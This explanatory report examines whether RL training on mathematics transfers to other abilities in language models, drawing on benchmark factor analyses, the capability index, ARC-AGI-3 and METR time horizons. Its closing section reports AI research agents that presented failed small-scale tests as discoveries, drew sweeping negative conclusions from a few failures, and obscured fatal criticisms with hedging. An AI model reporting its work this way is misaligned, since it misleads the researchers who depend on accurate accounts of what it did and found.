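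Individual answers show at least two kinds of failure. One task required a single call to a database for five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen made the call and stopped, but the RL copy went on to invent the rest of the conversation and call again, so the scorer marked it wrong. Another question was whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first, with a note that *Arthur's Magazine* ran from 1844 to 1846. Both models were told that the answer was *First for Women*. The original spotted the mistake, but the RL copy accepted it. Accepting the wrong answer is the kind of misjudgment that would matter in an inquiry, whereas the axolotl error was a failure to stop.

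SFT again did more damage. After imitating solutions by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 other tests, and Qwen got worse on ten.

### How the same practice could help and hurt

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by treating an answer as two steps. The model picks a strategy, such as checking every case or simplifying the algebra, and then carries it out. In their theory, RL makes the strategies that work on the practice problems more likely and the others less likely, but doesn't change how likely the successful strategies are relative to one another.

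Suppose the model always carries out its strategy correctly. After long training, its chance of solving a new task is

P(favoured strategies that solve the task) ÷ P(all favoured strategies),

where P is the probability that the original model would have picked them. For example, say that a model picks strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and that training favours A and B. The favoured strategies have a combined probability of 0.8.

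| What solves the new task | Chance before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 |
| Only B | 0.3 | 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 |
| Only C | 0.2 | 0 ÷ 0.8 = 0 |
| Either B or C | 0.5 | 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 |

The model has learned nothing about any of these tasks. It no longer uses up attempts on C, so it does better on tasks that need B and fails on tasks that need C.

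Identical training can also push two models in opposite directions if their starting probabilities differ. For example, there might also be a strategy D that never works, and a task that either B or C solves. Training again favours A and B.

| | A | B | C | D | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.17 |

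Both models begin with a 40% chance. Training removes both D, where model 1 wasted most of its attempts, and C, which model 2 relied on.

In this theory, SFT does more damage because it strengthens only the strategies in the worked solutions. If every solution uses A, the model learns to always use A and can no longer do even a task that needs B. The damage should be worse when the teacher's usual strategies differ from the student's, which fits the finding that Gemma lost more than Qwen from imitating a larger Qwen.

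To look for reweighting in real answers, Cheng and colleagues gave 240 questions to the original Qwen and its RL copy and collected 16 answers per question from each. An AI model grouped the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question was 3.24 for the original and 2.66 for the RL copy. On one programming question, the original used three methods, while the RL copy used one of them, a binary search, all 16 times.

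On the other hand, 12.7% of the RL copy's answers used a strategy that the original had not used on that question. This could mean that RL taught the model to apply new strategies, but the original's 16 answers per question are too few to tell. If the original used a strategy 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance (0.95<sup>16</sup>) that none of its 16 answers used it.

The theory shows that reweighting alone could produce a mixture of gains and losses, but it doesn't show that this is what happened. It assumes a fixed list of strategies, which excludes the possibility that training creates new ones. Its formula describes the end of very long training, but after 200 steps C would normally be rarer rather than gone. Because nobody can list a large model's strategies beforehand, the theory is more useful for explaining transfer afterwards than for predicting whether mathematics will help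 with, say, tax law.

### Does RL add abilities or bring out existing ones?

If RL only makes existing strategies more likely, practice at mathematics cannot give a model a new way of reasoning. Yang Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view of RL in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They reasoned that a model with a new ability should solve problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. They found that the RL models solved more problems when both had a few attempts at each, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts.

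A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen. The original model has a 20% chance of solving the easy problem on each attempt and a 0.5% chance of solving the hard one. RL raises the first chance to 60% but reduces the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt (Pass@1) rises from about 10% to 30%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both at least once, while the RL model would solve only the easy one.

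Cheng and colleagues ran this comparison with 1,024 real attempts per problem, before and after RL on mathematics.

| Test and model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
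| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The AIME 2024 and GPQA results follow Yue's pattern, but neither is strong evidence, because a high Pass@1024 can reflect lucky guesses as well as hidden ability. GPQA is multiple choice, so 1,024 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

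The differences on AIME are also small, only two problems out of 30 in each contest. On the 2024 contest, the original solved 27 problems and the RL copy solved 25. The original solved one of the two extra problems in only three of its 1,024 attempts, and the other in only one. On the 2025 contest, the RL copy solved two more problems than the original.

BoxNet is more informative because a plan for moving its coloured boxes to their targets is hard to get right by guessing. Both models solved many more BoxNet problems after practising only mathematics. In one problem, a blue box had to go to an adjacent square before reaching its target. The original Gemma failed all 1,024 times, while the RL copy succeeded 749 times.

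Even so, the original model might have found the right plan once in ten thousand attempts, and RL might have made that plan common. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a question of definition. The distinction matters less in fields where answers can't be checked quickly. A model there has to be right within its first few answers, so a rise in Pass@1 is a real improvement wherever the ability came from.

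RL can also make a model lose useful habits. A Qwen model trained with RL on both mathematics and programming failed all 1,024 attempts at a programming problem that the original model solved 375 times, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, the training raised the number of successes from 0 to 74.

The GURU team found that the effect of training depends on the size of the model and on the task. On AIME 2024, its trained 7-billion-parameter model fell behind the untrained original when both had more than 64 attempts, but its 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. On logic grid puzzles, both trained models solved problems that the originals did not. Asking the trained models for more varied answers also recovered some of the lost range of problems they could solve, so part of the loss came from repetition rather than from missing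 ability.

### From puzzles to mathematics

If RL could only make a model better at familiar problems, practice in one field should not let it solve new problems in another. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse direction, from puzzles to mathematics. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on grid puzzles such as Bridges, in which the player joins islands with the right number of bridges, and then gave it hard mathematics. In training, the model first imitated correct solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner, and then practised with RL.

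The researchers used two kinds of RL. The ordinary kind rewarded correct or partly correct grids. The other added a bonus for correct solutions whose reasoning the model would have been unlikely to produce before RL. OlymMATH-Hard, the main test, has 100 difficult problems.

| Stage | One attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 16% |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23% |
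| After imitation and ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29% |
| After imitation and RL with the bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

The researchers split each written solution into short steps to see what had changed. On OlymMATH-Hard, the original model averaged 2.8 steps per solution and almost never proposed a guess or abandoned one. After training to imitate puzzle solutions, it averaged 19.6 steps and both proposed and abandoned guesses. Ordinary RL then taught it to calculate and check for longer, but made it 70% less likely to try a guess and 80% less likely to back out of a failed approach. The bonus reversed much of both declines.

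This is good evidence that habits such as checking and backtracking can transfer from one structured field to another. It is weaker evidence for RL in particular, because much of the improvement came from imitation (SFT). On AIME 2025, imitation raised the single-attempt success rate from 9.4% to 27.0%, and ordinary RL added only 2.6 points. So SFT doesn't always prevent transfer, and it may help most when the model has not yet learned to reason at length.

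The value of the bonus is also uncertain. The model trained with it solved 16 problems that the ordinary RL model missed, but missed 9 that the ordinary model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time.

The puzzles could not have taught the original model a theorem, but its earlier training had included mathematics, and the puzzles taught it to use that mathematics better. Practice at mathematics might likewise help a model use medical facts from its earlier training. Even so, the best version solved about one in 30 of the problems on a single attempt, and only about a third when given 32 attempts.

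### Small models and checkable tests

The largest models in these controlled experiments have 32 billion weights, and companies' best models are far more capable. It's unclear whether transfer improves with capability. The GURU team saw much the same pattern across fields at 7 and 32 billion weights, and Hu and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the models they compared. However, more capable models have more medical and legal knowledge to reason with. The result for the small model, which scored close to chance on medical exams, doesn't show how the same training would affect a model with that knowledge.

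Most of the training was also short. Cheng and colleagues extended theirs from 200 steps to 350 and checked whether scores followed the curves they had fitted to the earlier results. The mathematics scores did, but the programming and planning scores deviated more. Companies train models for much longer, and neither the widening gap in Hu and colleagues' experiment nor the gains on BoxNet reliably predict how that affects performance outside mathematics.

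The most important limit on this evidence is the kind of tests used. Almost all of them, including those on law, medicine and finance, are scored with an answer key or a program. None requires a model to decide what to investigate over several weeks, so even perfect transfer to these tests would not show whether a model could conduct the hospital inquiry.

Developers may not need much transfer to a field if they can write checkable problems in it. When the GURU team trained one model on all six of its fields together, the model did about as well in each field as a copy trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. Hu and colleagues' small model did less well with a mixture, losing 3.6 points in mathematics. Transfer would be most valuable in fields where nobody can write such problems, but these experiments did not test those fields.

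## Does skill in mathematics predict general ability in AI, as it does in people?

Mathematical skill could be a sign of a model's other skills, as it is in people, even if practising mathematics does little to improve those skills. A teacher who hears that a new pupil is excellent at mathematics expects good work in English too, and is usually right. Whether the same inference works for AI depends on how closely models' abilities correlate, and why.

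### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations between the marks of 33 preparatory school boys in different subjects. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rise together perfectly, and 0 means that one does not help predict the other.

| | Classics | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | |
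| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Spearman proposed that every subject draws on one general factor, which he called *g*, plus something specific to the subject. A subject's "loading" is its correlation with *g*. If Spearman was right, the correlation between any two subjects should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.95 for classics, 0.86 for French, 0.81 for English and 0.77 for mathematics reproduce all six correlations between these subjects to within about 0.03. For example, the predicted correlation between English and mathematics is 0.81 × 0.77 ≈ 0.62, and the actual correlation is 0.64.

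The average of the squared loadings gives the share of the differences in marks that the factor accounts for:

(0.95² + 0.86² + 0.81² + 0.77²) ÷ 4 ≈ 72%.

With larger and more varied sets of tests, the figure is usually between 40% and 50%. Psychologists still disagree about whether a single ability causes the pattern or many abilities reinforce one another as children grow up.

Either way, the correlation makes mathematics a useful guide. A boy who is two standard deviations above average in mathematics is in about the top 2%. With a correlation of 0.64, the best guess is that he is 1.28 standard deviations above average in English, at about the 90th percentile. If marks follow a bell curve, the chance that he is below average in English is about 5%.

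### Skills that go together without transferring

A correlation between two skills doesn't mean that practising one improves the other. Chess players tend to do somewhat better than other people on intelligence tests, but this may be because clever children are more likely to take up chess and stick with it. To find out whether chess makes children cleverer, researchers have to teach it to one group of children and not to another.

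In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published early experiments on whether practice at one task improves performance at others. In one, people practised estimating the areas of small rectangles until they were much better at it, but they improved far less at estimating other shapes and larger sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share specific elements, such as a fact or a habit.

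Later research has mostly found that training in one skill does little to improve distant ones. In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools and found that pupils who had the lessons did about a third of a standard deviation better on mathematics and other tests. But few of the studies gave the comparison group a different new activity, so the gain could have come from the novelty of the lessons. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including chess, music and memory exercises. After they allowed for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, the average benefit to distant skills was about zero.

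A broad education improves general ability more than chess lessons do. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. A language model's initial training, on text about many subjects, is more like school than like chess lessons, so the human studies don't rule out general gains in AI.

### One dimension across many benchmarks

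Like people, AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. The 0.68 is about as high as the correlation between mathematics and classics among the schoolboys Spearman studied.

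*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) looks for a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 well-known benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The researchers call this strong evidence for a general capability, but also a weakness of current testing, since many benchmarks with different names may measure the same thing.

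Earlier studies had less uniform results. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, one analysis found a factor that loaded on every benchmark and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, alongside a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors were still related, with comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51. *ADELE technical blog* attributes these disagreements partly to changes in which models researchers test. A general factor describes differences within the group tested, so testing a different group can produce a different factor.

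Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. Of these, the hardest mathematics test, FrontierMath Tier 4, had the lowest weight, possibly only because most models of the time could solve almost none of it. Epoch AI also filled many gaps in the dataset with estimates from similar models, which could have made the scores look more alike than they were.

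The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Mathematics was therefore one of the areas where a model's results differed from its general level.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

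Since one dimension captures so much, Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks behind it at 41. No model has taken them all, so the index borrows a technique from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. It estimates each model's capability *C*, and each benchmark's difficulty *D* and slope *a*, from all the results together. The expected score is

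1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 10 points below it should score 27%. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

It also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores from around the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026:

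| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 166 | 164 |
| Mathematics | 170 (a record) | – |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra's mathematics score of 170 means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general score of 170. Epoch AI reports that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, so Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress. By this measure, leading models are fairly even, since the one that sets a record in mathematics is only slightly behind in software.

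These small gaps are also uncertain. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Fable 5.1 had 166 points, the same as Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as results come in, so an unchanged model's score can change. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. But in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scored 61 on the firm's general index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Fable 5.1. On the ECI, another general index, Astra was four points ahead of Sol. So whether its strength in mathematics came with a general advance depends on which benchmarks go into the average.

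### Why the scores rise together

Newer language models have usually been trained with more computing power and more text about every subject, so they improve at mathematics and history together even if neither subject helps the other. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. Model size matters as well. In Burnell's 2023 study, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights in a model.

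Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates its correlations, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. To see how large this effect could be, suppose that a model's score in each subject is the sum of a part that depends on its release date and a part of its own. The two subjects' own parts are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the part that depends on the date has variance *V*, the correlation between the subjects is

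*V* ÷ (*V* + 1).

*V* might be 9 among models from many years, giving a correlation of 0.9, but only 0.25 among models from one season, giving a correlation of 0.2. Someone choosing between two new models could then tell little about their skill in history from their mathematics scores, even though the chart of all models showed a strong relationship. Intelligence tests avoid this problem by comparing people with others of their own age.

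Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the remaining correlation. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

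The Claude pattern is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models became very good at both without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. The gap was narrowing by May 2026, when Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) put the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 within a point of their general scores. The narrowing is consistent with either world, because Anthropic might have trained harder on mathematics or its models might have improved generally. Large investments in specialised training data are stronger evidence for the contingent world, though developers could be making them even if the resulting skills do transfer.

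Why AI skills improve together matters most in fields without benchmarks, such as the investigation of hospital deaths. If one general ability underlies these skills, a model that is better at mathematics will also be better at investigating those deaths. If the skills improve together only because developers work on many of them at once, the model will get better at investigating only if a developer works on the skills the investigation needs.

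### Why correlation cannot show superiority over people

Suppose researchers give five models a mathematics test and a history test, and give the same tests to human experts in each subject. The scores here are invented.

| | Mathematics | History |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% |
| Model B | 30% | 38% |
| Model C | 50% | 46% |
| Model D | 70% | 54% |
| Model E | 90% | 62% |
| Human experts in the subject | 60% | 85% |

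The correlation between the models' scores is exactly 1, higher than in any real data, so a single factor explains all the variation. Model E scores highest of the models in both subjects, yet it scores 30 points above the mathematicians in mathematics and 23 points below the historians in history.

This is possible because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Taking 20 points off every model's history score would leave the correlation at 1, and the historians' scores aren't part of the calculation. Each extra point in mathematics goes with 0.4 of a point in history, so the line reaches the historians' 85% only at a mathematics score of 147.5%, above the 100% maximum. A later model might still catch up with the historians by improving at history after reaching 100% in mathematics, but only a history test with human participants could show that it had.

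The ECI has the same limitation. Epoch AI notes that it measures how hard tasks are for AI models, not for people. The separate indices also cannot show that mathematics has improved at the same rate as everything else, because the method puts them all on the same level as the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

A single ability score can fail when people are ranked alongside AI models, because a model can beat people on one test and lose to them on another. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered about half of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while skilled people from other fields answered about a third, even with web access. But GPT-4o scored only about 5% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

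### Points without a common unit

Model E's 30-point lead over the mathematicians is not necessarily bigger than its 23-point deficit against the historians, because a percentage point on one test is not equivalent to a point on the other. Suppose the history test has 100 questions and its designers add 50 easy ones that everybody gets right. Model E now scores 75% and the historians 90%, so the deficit has shrunk from 23 points to about 15, even though nobody's knowledge of history has changed.

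Points on a single test can also differ in value. With a slope of 0.1, a model that goes from 150 to 160 on the ECI should rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 150, but only from about 5% to 12% on one of difficulty 180. The first gain looks much larger, although the model has improved by the same amount in both cases.

The index is meant to supply the missing unit. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. A different curve might fit the results about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but with different distances between them. IQ has the same weakness. Test designers set the distances between scores by convention, so nobody can show that the step from 85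 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145.

Even on a sound scale of benchmark performance, equal gains might not be equally useful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by METR, a research group that evaluates AI. At that rate, a model that handles one-hour tasks would handle four-hour tasks after gaining 10 points and 16-hour tasks after gaining 10 more. The first 10 points would add three hours, and the next 10 would add 12.

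Some comparisons are still meaningful without a unit. If model E and the historians took the same test under fair conditions, the historians did better on it. But the scores can't show that AI is "twice as good" as people at mathematics, or that its lead there outweighs a shortfall elsewhere.

### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, has a more basic objection to inferring general ability from mathematical skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it masters harder and less familiar tasks with less built-in knowledge and less practice. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can raise it to almost any level with enough training data.

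In chess, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself before beating the best chess programs, while a grandmaster might play tens of thousands of games in a lifetime. AlphaZero was far better at chess, but by Chollet's measure it learned much more slowly.

Mathematical skill is a better sign of general ability in people than in AI, perhaps because people have limited time to practise. Someone who gets very good at mathematics probably learns quickly, which is also useful in law or medicine. A model that has practised on millions of problems may have reached the same level despite learning slowly.

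Chollet's puzzles are meant to test how well a solver handles unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% in December 2024, using a very large amount of computing power. Members of the public with no special training tried the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in 2025, and each puzzle was solved by at least two of them.

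The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player has to discover by trial and error what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games avoid language and outside knowledge. The score depends on finishing and on how few actions the player needs. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation that runs the tests, announced at the launch that humans scored 100% and the best AI 0.26%.

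Epoch AI had proposed telling a deep world from a contingent one by testing whether generally capable models do well at an unusual task that developers have not trained them for. ARC-AGI-3 is close to such a test, and at first these models did not do well on it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, although it had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. This looked like a striking confirmation of Chollet's argument.

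### GPT-6 Astra and the disputed 99.9%

OpenAI replied in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official test software discarded a model's reasoning after each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed long histories to fit in the model's memory, GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

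GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with both kinds of software. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different software. With the standard software, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in one generation.

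The higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with people's. Human players remember what they were just thinking, and OpenAI's software gives Astra something similar by preserving its reasoning. This gives the model no hints about how to win. With the standard software, Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward, a handicap no human player had.

The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, it is the median number of actions among those who finished. At maximum effort with OpenAI's software, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline is harder to beat than the typical person, because it leaves out people who gave up, but much easier to beat than the best players. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human for each level, but changed this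 because one unlucky early choice could spoil a score, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The March figure of 0.26% therefore comes from a stricter scoring rule than the September results.

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but it now says that Astra has passed the human level on this measure. Astra, which has record scores in mathematics, also learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who completed them. This seriously weakens the view that leading models have only memorised skills, but it does not refute all of Chollet's argument. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a player gains during the test, whereas his definition also counts everything learned beforehand, and Astra's training contained far more text and code than anyone could read in a lifetime.

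Astra's methods, more than its score, suggest that formal skill was useful beyond formal problems in this case. It won by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules and using its own algebra-like shorthand to record positions and plan moves. When ARC Prize let it write code in a separate trial, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. These are a mathematician's habits, and they worked on problems that nobody had stated in mathematical form.

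Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, welcomed the result, having argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) denies that the result proves general intelligence and expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent either. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. A player who doesn't understand a game can press a button and see what changes, whereas someone investigating a hospital's death rate can't rerun the year with different staff.

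## How does AI do on open-ended research that has no quick check?

Research on an unanswered question is closer to a hospital inquiry than ARC Prize's games are. The researcher has to decide what evidence would settle the question, notice when an approach has failed, and judge when an answer is good enough. No program can check those decisions. Most tests of AI on such work use research into AI itself, because many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI systems will soon do that research.

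### Time horizons

METR measures models by their time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's horizon as the time that skilled people typically take over tasks that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

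chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and *b* is 1. It would then complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 6¾ hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. So a model with a long horizon can still fail fairly often at an afternoon's work.

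*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's tasks, which are largely software work, is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold per year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

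The doubling time is more trustworthy than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that also holds for the new tasks, the true figure could be from about 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

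Equal multiples of the time a task takes people don't add equal difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains. According to METR (2026), only 31 of those 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, so estimates for the best models were based on few tasks until METR added longer ones.

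### METR's judgment tasks

The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Press accounts differ on that point, so the safer conclusion is only that the models did much worse at this task than at coding. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

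METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they are demanding judges of them, and an ordinary software engineer's ideas might have been no more useful to them than the AI's. No proof checker can score a philosophical argument, so people have to set the standard, and people may have an advantage at matching other people's ratings. These are reasons to doubt the size of the gap, but not to dismiss it. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

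The weakness had shown up before. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that every public model METR had tried had failed. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A hospital analyst has to make the same two choices before doing any calculations.

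### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. The projects came from two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. An agent took on the central question of each paper, and the researchers who had spent months on that question for the original paper graded the result as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and Kapoor's team, CRUX, calls this a shadow evaluation.

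For the first question, the agent had to find out whether a developer can break a language model's "persona", meaning its stable habits of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. Some differences between new and old data make it less accurate, but many are harmless. The agent had to design an alarm that, without access to the right answers, would sound only when accuracy had dropped. An analyst looking at a hospital's death rate has a similar problem, because the rate can change for harmless reasons.

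Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, extra computing power for experiments, and the open web. They could start helper agents and send their drafts to several AI reviewers. The authors of the original papers gave these scores:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
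| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered this part expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents also began well as researchers. Both sets of authors recognised the opening hypotheses as close to their own early ideas, and they found a few minor results interesting.

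### How the projects failed

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failings from the agents' logs, including poor judgment about what counts as publishable research. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, then presented the failures as discoveries. The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

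The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. The TabPFN agent's own AI reviewer had pointed out that six failed statistics don't prove that nothing would work, which is essentially Nguyen's objection. Neither that reviewer nor the one in the other project recommended acceptance in any round of revision. But the agents treated fatal criticisms much like trivial ones, narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, complained that the hedging often obscured what the agent had done and found.

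The agents rarely abandoned a bad idea and started again, though a researcher can do that even without a new idea. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods but settled on one method after five hours. The TabPFN agent discarded all its approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that the task was impossible. The main agents also rarely turned to helper agents that had no memory of the failed attempts and could have made a fresh start.

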